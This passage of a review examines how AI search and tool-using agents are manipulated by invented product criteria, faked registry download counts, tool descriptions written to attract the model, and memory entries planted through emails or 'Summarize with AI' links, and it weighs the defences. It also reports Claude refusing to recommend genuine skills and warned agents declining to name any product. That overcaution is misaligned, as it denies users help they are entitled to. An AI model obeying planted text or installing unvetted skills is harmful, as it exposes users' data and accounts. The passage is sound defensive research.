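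An invented danger can also raise a listing's rank. In *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads*, Davidson, Šakota and colleagues (2026) had models rank seven listings for beauty products, supplements, jobs or rental homes. One listing stated, truthfully, that it was free of something that doesn't exist, and a simulated search result described that thing as harmful. Claude models and Gemini 3.1 Pro moved the listing up in most of the four categories, while GPT-5.4 and the Grok models were much less affected.

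Claude's position here is very different from its position in SearchGEO, but caution may explain both results. A cautious model is reluctant to recommend an unfamiliar brand and quick to steer a user away from an unfamiliar hazard. Claude models and Gemini 3.1 Pro were also especially likely to look up the unknown term when they had a search tool, as a careful researcher would.

None of these tests includes Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, the leading public models in December 2026. Their resistance to planted evidence is unknown.

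### Warnings, frameworks and provenance tags

The simplest defence tested in SafeSearch, a short reminder that websites may be unreliable, did little. Having GPT-4.1-mini check each result separately roughly halved the attacks' success rate, although it caught only 44% of the bad pages. The same model often relied on such pages when answering a question, so recognising a bad source and acting on that seem to be separate problems.

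Chen and colleagues tried a longer warning that told the agent to rank sources by quality and look for two or three independent ones. They also ran the models in OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal AI agents, with its standard instructions and tools. The table shows overall attack success.

| Model | Basic agent | With the warning | In OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 24.6% | 34.1% |
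| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17.4% | 6.1% | 13.6% |

The warning helped all three models, but it left Gemini 3 Flash about as vulnerable to the citation chain as before (66% without it, 68% with it). Telling a model to look for several sources helps little when the attacker has supplied several. OpenClaw helped two models but made Gemini 3 Flash much more vulnerable to forged authority (27% without it, 59% with it). Chen and colleagues don't know which part of OpenClaw caused this.

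The models in OpenClaw also had to be told to search. Without that instruction, MiniMax M2.7 searched in only 0.3% of cases and would have looked almost perfectly safe because it would almost never have encountered the planted pages.

Bi and colleagues found that after a warning, the share of runs in which an agent looked for and opened independent evidence about the brand rose from about 2% to 17%. Warned agents still endorsed the brand in 29% of runs with a bare claim and 39% with apparent corroboration. Bi and colleagues conclude that verification rarely leads to recovery, but their counts suggest that checking usually worked and that agents seldom did it once they had accepted the brand. Across all ten models, warned agents went back and checked a brand they had already accepted in only 23 recorded runs, and they dropped it in 17 of those. The count is incomplete because GPT-5.6-sol's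 records don't include its assessment of the brand before its final answer.

The warning also increased token use by about a quarter on average, and a judge rated the answers of all ten models as less useful, by 0.01 to 0.27 points on a scale from 0 to 2. Letting a model reason before it answered seems to offer a better tradeoff in the two models tested. Without the warning, reasoning cut endorsements from 48% to 38% for Kimi-K3 and from 50% to 34% for Qwen3.8-27B.

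Luo and colleagues compared a similar warning, which they call verification prompting, with three other defences against the invented criterion. The table combines the results for Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

| Defence | Promoted product is top pick, under attack | Best product is top pick, under attack | Best product is top pick, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 73.1% | 100% |
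| Removing pages with instructions | 20.0% | 73.1% | 100% |
| Cancelling searches that stray from the question | 20.0% | 75.0% | 100% |
| Verification prompting | 8.8% | 66.2% | 86.2% |
| Provenance tagging | 15.0% | 78.1% | 100% |

Verification prompting more than halved the attack's success, but it also made the agents choose the best product less often, with or without an attack. In many runs they declined to name a winner, which may be acceptable for a medical question but is annoying when someone is choosing a robot vacuum.

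Provenance tagging, the researchers' own proposal, records why the agent ran each search. If the agent searches for a named concept that only one site has mentioned so far, the system tags the pages it finds, and the agent must not let claims found only on tagged pages decide the answer. A search for an invented criterion will find pages about it, but those pages don't show that anyone else considers it important. In the earlier formula, tagging keeps *m* at 1 when one site has led the agent to all the others.

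In runs without an attack, the method wrongly tagged only 3.8% of the searches or pages it judged, and it didn't stop the agents from finding the best product. But it took effect in only 21% of attacked runs, often because the first search had already found the criterion on more than one page. It also counts websites rather than authors. When a second planted site mentioned the criterion, the attack's success rate was 17.5% with tagging and 18.8% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A stronger version would need evidence about who runs each site and when the pages first appeared.

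### When the recommendation is an install command

Chen and colleagues also tested recommendations for skills, which are add-on packages that give an AI agent instructions or code for a task. They asked the two most resistant models in the main test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, which OpenClaw skill to install for each of ten high-stakes jobs.

With ordinary search results, GPT-5.4-mini gave a reasonable answer to all ten requests, while Claude gave no useful answer to any. In eight of them, Claude rejected OpenClaw, which is real software, or the idea of an OpenClaw skill. When three planted sources recommended a skill that doesn't exist, Claude again refused every time, while GPT-5.4-mini recommended the skill and gave the install command in all ten cases.

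Chen and colleagues repeated the attack with six tasks, such as payroll and trading, on each of three skill platforms. GPT-5.4-mini accepted the invented skill in 17 of 18 cases, the larger GPT-5.5 in 16 and Claude in none. GPT-5.4-mini may have resisted fake supplements mainly because its training covered real ones. That would explain the reversal, since its training can't cover every new software package. The researchers didn't test this explanation.

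Claude's refusals seem to depend on the product and the stakes. It didn't wrongly reject anything in three ordinary questions about another agent platform or in eight about other developer tools. When the researchers changed four OpenClaw tasks so that the skill would only read information, for example summarising flight prices instead of booking flights, Claude stopped rejecting OpenClaw but still gave no useful answer in three of the four. The numbers are small, but Claude, which had a perfect score against fake skills, also refused to recommend genuine ones.

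GPT-5.4-mini's mistake would also be harder to undo than a bad shopping tip. An agent with permission to install software could run the command immediately, whereas a person who reads about an invented password manager still has to find and buy it.

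## Tool and skill selection: the ClawHub download count

Chen and colleagues tested agents that looked for skills on the open web. An agent can also search a registry, a public catalogue of skills or tools that other people have written. ClawHub is the registry for OpenClaw, and anyone can publish there. Each skill comes with a file that tells the agent what the skill does, when to use it and what other software it needs. Some skills also include scripts for the agent to run.

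A false document can give the user a wrong answer, whereas a malicious skill can run code on the user's computer with whatever access the agent has. For many OpenClaw users, that access includes work chats, private files and financial accounts.

### How an agent picks a skill

The registry's search scores each skill and returns a list, and the language model then chooses from the list. According to Silverfort's *Hijacking trust*, ClawHub's score in early 2026 depended partly on how well a skill's text matched the request and partly on its download count. The model saw each skill's name, summary and score.

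Suppose a registry combines text match and popularity with this invented formula:

$$\text{score}=\text{text match}+0.1\,\log_{10}(1+\text{downloads})$$

| Skill | Text match | Downloads | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office suite | 0.70 | 10,000 | 1.10 |
| Calendar helper | 0.80 | 100 | 1.00 |
| New skill | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| New skill with a false count | 0.80 | 4,000 | 1.16 |

The false count moves the new skill from last place to first, although its text and code haven't changed. The logarithm keeps very popular skills from dominating every search by shrinking their lead, but this also makes it easier for a false count to catch up. Here 4,000 false downloads add 0.36 to a score, almost as much as the 0.40 added by 10,000 genuine ones.

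For the model's choice, Mo, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Attractive Metadata Attack*, write

$$t^{*}=\arg\max_{t\in T}S(q,m_t)$$

Here *T* is the set of tools on offer, *q* is the request and its context, *m*ₜ is the metadata of tool *t* (its name, description and list of inputs), and *S* is the model's preference. Unlike a download count, *S* is not stored by the system, so outsiders can only infer it from what the model picks.

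The registry's ranking can influence this second step too. In early tests for *ToolTweak* (2025), Sneh, Yan and colleagues found that the model Qwen 2.5 strongly preferred whichever tool came first in the list, so they shuffled the order in their main experiment.

### Two test skills on ClawHub

Early in 2026, when OpenClaw was still called Clawdbot, the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly published a skill with a deliberately harmless back door. Because the download counter lacked checks, O'Reilly was able to raise the skill's count above 4,000, which put it at the top of the registry's download chart. The Stack reported that developers in seven countries downloaded the skill before O'Reilly ended the experiment.

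Peter Steinberger, who created the assistant, told critics that it was a free hobby project less than three months old and that most non-technical people shouldn't install it yet. That is a reasonable defence of unfinished software, but the project already had 83,000 GitHub stars, and visitors to the registry could not tell that the download counts were unreliable.

Silverfort, a company that sells identity security for people and AI agents, ran a similar test in March. It published a skill for managing Outlook email and calendars. Silverfort requested more than 20,000 false downloads, and the skill rose to first place in its category. Over six days, users' agents ran it about 3,900 times, in more than 50 cities and at several public companies. Each run sent the user's name and the computer's domain name to Silverfort.

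Silverfort also asked an OpenClaw agent to choose a skill for email and calendar tasks. The agent picked the test skill and explained that it had the highest score, which the false downloads had inflated. A single choice can't show how often agents make this mistake, but it does show that an agent may trust a skill because of its popularity score without checking where the score came from.

Silverfort reported the problem on March 16, and OpenClaw's developers fixed it in less than 24 hours.

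The figure of 3,900 counts runs, not people. If an agent used the skill once an hour, it would run 144 times in six days, so about 27 computers could produce the total. The spread over 50 cities suggests there were more users than that, but some of the runs may have come from automated security checks. In O'Reilly's much smaller test, 16 developers in seven countries installed the skill within eight hours.

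Neither test included an identical skill with an accurate count, so it is unclear how many of the installations the false count caused. Silverfort also has a commercial reason to stress the danger, and its report recommends the company's own OpenClaw plugin. The quick fix is good evidence that the flaw was real, but not that the effect was as large as the report implies.

Criminals have published malicious skills on ClawHub. Koi's *clawhavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* describes an audit of all 2,857 skills then in the registry, 12% of which were malicious. *ClawdPwned* examined 2,556 skills and judged 49 of them, or 2%, likely to be malicious. The registry was a similar size in both audits, so much of the gap probably comes from different criteria. JFrog's *Anatomy of a Deception* describes a malicious skill with more than 5,000 downloads in less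 than three weeks. Given the two demonstrations, it is hard to know how many of those downloads were genuine.

### Downloads and stars on other platforms

Download counts can mislead even when nobody is trying to cheat. For *Download pumping*, Tenable published a test package on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code, and repeatedly republished it with only the version number changed. Each new version got about 136 downloads, presumably from automated systems that copy or scan new releases. At that rate, a package with 20 routine updates would have about 2,700 downloads before anyone chose to use it.

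On GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code, users can give a project a star, and many developers look at the number of stars when they choose software. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) searched 326 million stars, given between July 2019 and December 2024, for two patterns. One was an account that starred a single project and then did almost nothing else. The other was a group of at least 50 accounts that kept starring the same projects within 30-day periods, as they might if a vendor were using them to deliver stars by a deadline.

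The researchers found 6.0 million suspected fake stars. Some were on projects that had probably not sought them, since fake accounts also star famous projects to look normal. The researchers therefore kept only projects where suspected fakes made up over 10% of all stars. Each project also needed at least one month with more than 50 suspected fakes, making up more than half of that month's stars. This left 18,617 projects, 301,000 accounts and 3.81 million suspected fake stars.

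Suspected fake stars never exceeded about 1% of a month's total, but they were concentrated on projects that were gaining attention. In July 2024, the worst month, 16.66% of the projects that gained at least 50 stars appeared to have had a fake-star campaign.

The evidence is statistical, but it fits the fact that 90% of the projects had disappeared from GitHub by January 2025, compared with 5% of a random sample. Judging by their names, most of the deleted projects offered pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, which are common disguises for malware. When He and colleagues tested the detector on a known malware campaign, it found 81% of the projects involved. They point out that even a detector that was right 99% of the time would have wrongly flagged about 180 projects, so they avoid naming projects that aren't obviously malicious.

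Buying stars attracted few genuine ones. In the researchers' statistical model, a project that doubled the fake stars it gained in one month could expect about 5% more genuine stars the next month, compared with about 29% more if it had doubled its genuine stars. After two months, projects that had gained more fake stars tended to gain slightly fewer genuine ones. The model doesn't prove cause and effect, because a careless developer might both buy stars and neglect the project.

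A short-lived boost is of little use to a company that wants lasting customers, but it may be enough for malware. Of the projects with fake-star campaigns, 84% were active for less than ten days. Silverfort's skill ran 3,900 times in six days.

### A score for software flaws

Activity counts also influence what security teams fix first. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a known software flaw in the next 30 days. It uses 1,477 features of each flaw, including how often people mention it on social media and whether anyone has published code to exploit it.

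In December 2024, Ikar, a data scientist at the security company Morphisec, tested whether false activity could change the score (*Exploiting Trusted Systems*, 2024). Ikar chose one little-discussed flaw and created fake social media posts and an empty code project about it. The flaw's score rose from 0.1 to 0.14, and its rank from the 41st percentile to the 51st.

These scores must be percentages, although Ikar presents them as probabilities. According to the software company Minimus, about 88% of flaws score 10% or lower, so a flaw with a 10% chance of exploitation would rank far above the 41st percentile. The estimated chance of exploitation therefore rose from about 1 in 1,000 to 1.4 in 1,000. The percentile rose by ten points only because so many flaws score close to zero. A team that repaired every flaw scoring above 10% would have ignored this one before and after the test.

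The test covered a single flaw, and Ikar acknowledges that something else could have changed the score. That is unlikely because the score had changed only once before, more than a year earlier. The result suggests that outsiders can move an EPSS score slightly, but not that they can push a harmless flaw to the top of a repair list. Morphisec, which sells a product for prioritising such risks, reasonably advises teams not to rely on EPSS alone.

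### Descriptions that attract the model

Tool developers write their own names and descriptions, so they can influence the model's choice without manipulating a download count. Mo and colleagues tested this in ten simulated settings, such as IT operations and portfolio management. They added a malicious tool with specially written metadata to the agent's normal tools and counted how often the agent used it. The attacker knew the agent's field and its other tools in some tests and neither in others. The last two columns show results when the agent's instructions told it to reject suspicious tools.

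| Model | Attacker informed | Attacker uninformed | Informed, with warning | Uninformed, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 95.6% | 83.1% | 89.0% | 60.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 76.6% | 90.4% | 57.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 94.5% | 39.0% | 94.5% | 33.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 81.4% | 23.1% | 77.1% | 11.2% |

The study's best-known range, 81% to 95%, applies only to the informed attacker. It is fair to assume an informed attacker for a specialised tool, because anyone can look up its competitors in a public registry. The results for the uninformed attacker are a better guide for a tool meant to attract every kind of request.

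Even when the researchers simply asked a language model to write appealing metadata, an informed attacker succeeded 72% to 90% of the time. The agents also usually completed the user's task, so the user would have had little reason to suspect anything.

Sneh and colleagues measured how much a tool's description affects how often models choose it over equally suitable tools. They took ten tasks, such as forecasting the weather or checking an email address, and found five real tools for each. Models chose a tool with its original description for about 20% of requests, as they would by chance. After an automated method rewrote the tool's name and description, they chose it for between 34% and 82% of requests, depending on the model.

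The researchers did even better on five of the six models by adding the same few sentences of praise to every target's description, including invented claims about its popularity. The average selection rate rose to 65%, compared with 56% for the automated method. This gives honest developers a reason to boast as well, especially if they earn money each time an agent uses their tool.

Boasts are easy for a person to spot, so later studies tried subtler wording. In *Implicit Manipulation for Skill Selection in LLM Agents with Semantic Matching* (September 2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues altered both a skill's description and a ready-made prompt that a user might copy from a prompt-sharing site. The two texts used matching ideas but never told the agent which skill to choose. When agents chose among seven skills, the target skill's average selection rate across eight models rose from 15.2%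 to 63.5%.

This figure assumes the user has installed the skill and copied the matching prompt. When users wrote their own prompts and only the description differed, the rate rose from 15.4% to 27.4%. That is still a large commercial advantage, but a much less alarming security result.

Better models were not safer in this test. Llama 2, the oldest model, shifted least towards the target, by 11.5 percentage points, while GPT-4o shifted by about 70 and GPT-5.1 by about 66. A model that is better at matching requests to descriptions may also respond more strongly to a description written to match the request.

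In October, Dai, Sun and Tao (2026), in *Spoofing the Toolbox*, tested malicious tools that imitate a particular honest one. Given ten tools, the agent chose the imitation in 88% of cases on the model they used to develop the tool descriptions. On four other models the average was 82%, with a high of 92% on GPT-5. Offering the first model 20 tools instead of ten lowered the rate only to 80%.

Dai and colleagues also retested Mo and colleagues' method. Its average success rate on the four other models was 65%, well below the original figures for an informed attacker. The two studies used different models, tasks and rival tools, so neither study's figures are a general success rate.

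Participants found the new method's description about as suspicious as the honest one. When they ranked six descriptions of a tool from most suspicious (1) to least suspicious (6), the new method's description averaged 4.00 and the honest one 4.03. Reading a tool's description before approving it may therefore give users little protection.

### Counting downloads more carefully

When Silverfort tested ClawHub, the registry already limited repeated requests and ignored repeat downloads of a skill by the same user within an hour. Silverfort could still inflate the download count because ClawHub's counter did not apply these rules consistently. To prevent this, a registry has to check every change to a count.

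Hourly deduplication is also fairly weak, since it lets one user add 24 downloads a day. Counting each user once would be stricter, and requiring people to log in would help too. But fake accounts can get around these limits, as they can in recommender systems. GitHub requires an account for every star and still has millions of suspected fake stars.

He et al. suggest giving more weight to established users and to evidence of real use. Only 78 of the 18,617 projects with fake-star campaigns appeared in the available records of GitHub's Trending page, which cover five programming languages. This suggests that the page's ranking filters out most of them. Measures of real use could also be harder to fake. Of 738 packages linked to the suspected projects, 70% had no other open-source packages depending on them despite their stars, though the same would be true of an honest new package.

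### Knowing the publisher

An attacker can replace a skill more easily than a verified publisher account. If a registry confirms that one skill is malicious, it can investigate everything else from the same account. This would have helped on ClawHub, where two of the five malicious skills that *ClawdPwned* names came from one publisher. Verification helps less before anyone has noticed a problem, because new attackers and new honest developers both lack a record.

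A familiar name can also mislead. When a trademark dispute forced Clawdbot to change its name, impersonators took over its old account names within hours, O'Reilly told The Stack. Verification has to link an account to a real person or organisation, and the registry has to show users which accounts are verified.

Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* recommends that each organisation maintain its own list of approved skills. It also advises fixing the version of each skill, so that an update can't silently replace reviewed code. An agent restricted to this list can't install a skill just because it has a high download count. However, somebody has to review every skill, and employees must wait for new ones.

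### Scanning code and descriptions

Many registries now scan skills automatically. An audit on ClawHub, which includes results from an NVIDIA scanner, found that one skill promised daily notifications but lacked the code to send them. Comparing a skill's description with its code can expose false claims that sound reasonable.

Scanners are much less reliable against someone trying to evade them. Trail of Bits tested ClawHub's scanner, another from Cisco and three used by the marketplace skills.sh. Each of the five let at least one malicious test skill through. Three of the four test skills took less than an hour to create. An attacker can keep changing a skill and running it through a public scanner until it passes.

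Four skills that experts built to avoid detection can't show what share of ordinary malware the scanners catch, but real attackers have got through too. Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, described two malicious skills that appeared on ClawHub in May 2026, one with the status "Pass" and the other with "Review".

A stricter scanner would also block more legitimate skills. Trail of Bits found that Anthropic's own skills for office documents contain a step that has a legitimate purpose but would look highly suspicious in a stranger's code. A scanner can recognize that purpose only by relying on the explanation that comes with the skill.

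Filters for the text of prompts and descriptions did even worse. Wang and colleagues tried two prompt-injection detectors on their subtle manipulations:

| Detector | Manipulated inputs blocked | Honest inputs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 25.4% | 26.5% |
| PIGuard | 23.1% | 37.5% |

Both detectors look for instructions, and they blocked honest inputs more often than manipulated ones. Seven technically experienced reviewers did no better at catching the manipulation. They blocked it in only 2.9% of their judgements, but blocked open instructions to choose the skill 91.4% of the time.

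### Rewriting descriptions in neutral language

A registry can have a language model rewrite every description in the same factual style before an agent sees it. Sneh and colleagues tested this defence against the added praise and against their automated method, both with and without letting the method adapt to the defence. The table shows how often the agent chose the promoted tool.

| Model | Automated method | After rewriting | Adapted to rewriting | Added praise | Praise after rewriting |
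|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 81.6% | 48.6% | 59.7% | 68.6% | 30.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 73.6% | 63.3% | 67.9% | 76.4% | 37.5% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 50.7% | 32.7% | 44.8% | 89.4% | 22.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 48.6% | 30.1% | 37.5% | 56.1% | 21.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 45.9% | 34.3% | 46.7% | 61.2% | 32.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.9% | 27.2% | 34.4% | 38.1% | 20.4% |

Rewriting the descriptions removed most of the benefit of simple praise, bringing three of the six models close to the fair share of 20%. It was less effective against the automated method, especially once the method had adapted. One likely reason is that the defence left names unchanged. In another test, models strongly preferred one of two tools that were identical except for the number at the end of their names. A registry could assign neutral names too, although users might then struggle to find a product they know.

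A faithful rewrite in neutral language will still repeat a developer's false claims, such as that a tool covers every country. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest writing descriptions from a skill's full documentation, with fixed headings for its purpose, inputs, abilities and limits. They acknowledge that false documentation would still get through, and that too much standardisation could hide real differences between skills.

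### Limiting what a new skill can do

The remaining defence is to reduce the harm when an agent chooses badly. *ClawdPwned* proposes that each skill declare the access it needs and receive only the passwords relevant to its job. It also proposes asking the user to confirm each action.

O'Reilly argues that people who repeatedly see the same confirmation request stop reading it and click "Allow", as many do with cookie notices. They would see fewer requests if they were asked only about unusual or irreversible actions, such as sending money.

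Limits also need to be built into the software rather than given to the model as instructions. Mo and colleagues told their agents that certain personal details were private, but an informed attacker's tool usually obtained them just by listing them as required inputs. A program that withheld those details would not depend on the model's judgement.

Permissions for each skill are still fairly coarse. An email skill has to read email, so a malicious one could do serious damage without exceeding its declared access. Restricting where a skill can send data would help more, and could have kept users' details from reaching Silverfort's server. Even a legitimate tool can do harm if an agent gives it the wrong file or recipient. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *Subverting Tool Arguments* that altered tool descriptions can cause such errors, with an average success rate of 95% on one benchmark.

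A registry could give new skills narrow permissions and widen them as the skills earn a good record, much as Resnick and Sami proposed limiting the influence of new accounts. A new calendar skill might at first be allowed to read appointments but not send invitations. Honest developers would then have to attract their first users with a skill that lacks some of its intended features.

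## Assistant memory: planted preferences

An assistant with long-term memory saves notes about a person's preferences, plans and past tasks, then brings some of them into later conversations. A false note can change the assistant's advice, and what it chooses to do within its permissions, long after the conversation that produced the note.

### Scoring a memory

Park, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, published the classic design for deciding which notes to bring back. They built a simulated town of 25 characters, each run by a language model that had to recall relevant events from a long log. Their system gives each memory *m* a score for the current situation *q*:

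$$\text{score}(m,q)=\alpha_1\,\text{recency}(m)+\alpha_2\,\text{importance}(m)+\alpha_3\,\text{relevance}(m,q)$$

Recency starts at 1 and shrinks by 0.5% for every hour of game time since the system last retrieved the memory, so it halves in about six days. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the language model assigns when it stores the memory. For example, cleaning a room gets a 2 and asking someone out on a date gets an 8. Relevance is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the memory and the situation. The system rescales each measure so that the lowest value among the memories becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, then adds the three with every weight α set to 1. According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), most retrieval-based memories still use this scheme.

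Suppose a user asks an assistant where to buy museum tickets. The assistant has three memories but room for only two of them, and a ticket reseller planted the third. The arrows lead from the raw values to the rescaled ones.

| The user... | Hours since last use → recency | Importance | Similarity → relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| prefers to buy from the museum itself | 200 → 0 | 4 → 0 | 0.80 → 1 | 1.00 |
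| is getting married in May | 50 → 0.70 | 9 → 1 | 0.20 → 0 | 1.70 |
| trusts the reseller for all bookings | 10 → 1 | 7 → 0.60 | 0.70 → 0.83 | 2.43 |

The planted note ranks first. The user's real preference ranks below a note about a wedding, which has nothing to do with tickets, and isn't retrieved. The reseller's wording affects both relevance and importance, because the model rates importance from the note's text. If the system hadn't retrieved the planted note for a month, the note would score 1.43 and rank last. But each retrieval resets a note's recency score, so a note that is retrieved often continues to count as recent.

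### What current products disclose

OpenAI gives no such formula for ChatGPT. Its help page *Memory in ChatGPT* says only that ChatGPT decides which information is relevant to a response. Depending on the user's plan and region, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail.

The way ChatGPT writes memories has also changed. The first version, from 2024, relied on strong cues, such as a user asking it to remember a trip. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, published in June 2026, describes a background process that builds a summary from many past chats and revises it as time passes. According to Anthropic, Claude saves memories on its own or when the user asks, and keeps a separate memory for each project.

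A background process could make planting a preference easier, since the planted text may no longer need to ask the assistant to remember anything, or harder, since the text has to compete with everything else the user has discussed. OpenAI's published evaluations cover recall, following preferences and staying current, but not resistance to planted text.

### "Summarize with AI" buttons

Some web pages have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the reader's own assistant with a request for a summary already filled in. In *Manipulating AI memory for profit* (February 2026), Microsoft reported that companies were adding a second request, asking the assistant to remember them as trusted sources or to recommend them in future. The reader gets the summary and may never notice the second request.

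Microsoft's security researchers spent 60 days reviewing links to AI assistants in email traffic. They found over 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health, finance and legal services. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. Free tools make the buttons easy to add, and the toolmakers advertise these tools as a way to build a presence in AI memory.

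These figures count attempts; Microsoft did not report how many people clicked, how often an assistant stored the request, or how much its later advice changed. In Microsoft's one demonstration, which used a fictional website, the assistant's saved memories afterwards listed the site as a trusted source. Microsoft's examples of harm, such as a finance chief who commits millions to the wrong cloud provider, are hypothetical. Microsoft notes that the effect varied between assistants and over time. Because the count comes from email traffic, it probably misses many buttons that people find while browsing.

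The defence that much GEO is ordinary editing hardly applies here, because someone who clicks the button has asked for a summary, not a lasting change to their assistant's advice. Google's spam policy covers similar promotion in Google's search answers, but not in a person's private assistant.

Microsoft says its Copilot assistant filters known prompt-injection patterns, separates users' instructions from outside content and lets people review their saved memories. In several cases, previously reported behaviour no longer occurred. Microsoft gives no success rates for these protections. Separating instructions from outside content is especially hard here because the link puts the company's words into the user's message. Other assistant makers don't appear to have responded publicly to the report.

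### Early attacks and their assumptions

Research on poisoning agents' memories first assumed a stronger attacker. *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) gave the attacker direct write access to the memory or document store, and tested agents for driving, answering questions and working with health records. The planted entries made up less than 0.1% of the store, yet the agents retrieved them 82% of the time and the whole attack succeeded 63% of the time. The attack also required a trigger phrase in the user's request, without which the agents performed almost normally.

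*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack in which an ordinary user with no direct access to an agent's memory sends requests that lead the agent to save misleading records, such as one that confuses two patients. On average across three agents, 98.2% of attempts to store such records succeeded, and 76.8% of attacks changed the agent's reasoning as intended. But MINJA assumes that all users share one memory or that the attacker can get into the victim's account. A shared memory is more plausible in a hospital's system than in a personal assistant.

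MINJA also did much worse when the memory already held legitimate entries. Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, found that with an empty memory it succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on Llama 3.1. When the memory started with six legitimate entries, two of them about the targeted patient, success fell to 7% and 0%. The test used only one pair of patients and a simple retriever that compares spelling, so these rates may not apply elsewhere.

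Competition from honest entries does not stop every attack. *MEMSAD* (2026) found that in a memory of 1,000 entries, the honest entries diluted MINJA by a factor of 4.6 and another attack without a trigger by a factor of 7.1. The system still retrieved AgentPoison's entries every time the trigger appeared.

### Planting a memory by email

Three studies assume only that the agent reads something an outsider wrote. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) sent emails and calendar invitations to an office assistant. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested 3,240 cases on OpenClaw and Hermes, another open-source agent. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted one text in a tool's output and followed the agent through later tasks.

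| Study | Tested on | Planted text stored | Effect on later behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torres and colleagues | Five memory systems, four models | 98% | 60%, on requests chosen to match the text |
| Dash and colleagues | OpenClaw | 34% | 17% of stored entries |
| Dash and colleagues | Hermes | 67% | 65% of stored entries |
| Yang and colleagues | Five memory systems | 61–99% | 8–21% of all later tasks |

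The last column mixes three measures. Torres and colleagues tested each memory with the kind of request it was meant to affect, while Yang and colleagues counted every later task, including many where the planted text was irrelevant. Dash and colleagues left out cases where the agent never stored the text. If those cases are included and each type of attack is weighted equally, the agent's behaviour changed in about 5% of cases on OpenClaw and 43% on Hermes.

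Both of those agents ran on the same language model, so the software around the model must account for the difference. Hermes saves information more readily and loads its saved memory into every new session, while OpenClaw reads its memory only when the agent runs a search. Once Hermes has saved a planted entry, the entry therefore doesn't have to pass any further ranking. The two agents differed most in how often they stored false statements that looked like ordinary facts, which OpenClaw stored 8% of the time and Hermes 65%.

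Yang and colleagues traced the whole path from storage to action in five open-source memory systems. The table gives their results with GPT-5.6 Luna and text they had not tuned to any system.

| Memory system | Runs that stored the text | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks that followed it | Runs that followed it at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 21% | 46% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 20% | 39% |
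| Letta | 99% | 65% | 15% | 17% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 8% | 15% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 8% | 25% |

Stored text did not always influence the agent. In one run, Graphiti saved the text word for word but left it out of the facts it later returned to the agent. When a system did return the text, the agent followed it about a quarter of the time in four systems and 14% of the time in Mem0. Text that the researchers had tuned to each system was more effective, influencing 9% to 46% of later tasks.

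A long history of honest conversations again weakened the attack. After about 50 of them, the planted text influenced at most 5.3% of later tasks, and none in Letta. Memora had the 5.3% rate, but 45% of its runs still followed the text at least once because a run averaged about 22 tasks.

### One entry, many answers

A planted memory can resurface in conversations about other topics, whereas a planted web page can affect an answer only if a search returns it for that question. In four of the five systems, Yang and colleagues saw agents follow a planted entry during tasks outside the area it was written for, such as banking or travel, though less often than within it.

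An agent that follows a planted memory may save a record of what it did, and that record becomes another copy of the planted content. In the test with untuned text, the retrieved memories included these later copies in 18% to 40% of the tasks where planted material was retrieved. Several matching memories can make a false preference look like an established habit, and deleting the original may not remove the copies.

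According to OpenAI, ChatGPT may also use remembered details to write a web search query, for example by adding a person's diet to a restaurant search. A planted preference could therefore affect which pages the assistant finds, as well as how it judges them.

The user has little chance to notice a planted preference, because an answer based on one may just look well personalised, whereas an answer based on a web page often cites the page. But a planted preference normally affects only the person whose assistant stored it, while one comment on a popular Reddit thread can reach everyone who asks about the subject.

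### Seeing and deleting memories

The most widely available remedy is to let people inspect what their assistant remembers. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* (August 2026) promises that users can see everything Claude remembers, topic by topic, and edit or delete it. ChatGPT shows a summary that users can correct, but OpenAI warns that the summary doesn't include everything. ChatGPT may also list sources below an answer that uses personal information. The list could help someone trace an odd recommendation to a planted note, but it may also be incomplete.

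Completely deleting a ChatGPT memory can take several steps because the same information may be in the summary, a saved memory, an old chat and a connected app. Deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory that came from it.

These controls are useful after someone becomes suspicious, but few people are likely to check regularly what their assistant has saved. Those who do check may mistake a planted note, such as one that they trust a certain travel site, for something they once said. None of the studies measured how often users find planted entries. Microsoft suggests asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation and give references. The references may help more than the explanation, since the search agents in SearchGEO overrated their own manipulated answers.

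Keeping a separate memory for each project limits the damage from a planted preference, even if no one notices the preference. If Claude stores one in a project, for example, it should not affect other projects.

### Labelling where a memory came from

A source label lets a system treat a stranger's email differently from the user's own words. Torres and colleagues built three versions of a policy that decides what to store. In the middle one, a language model scores each candidate from 0 to 1 on four points, and the system calculates

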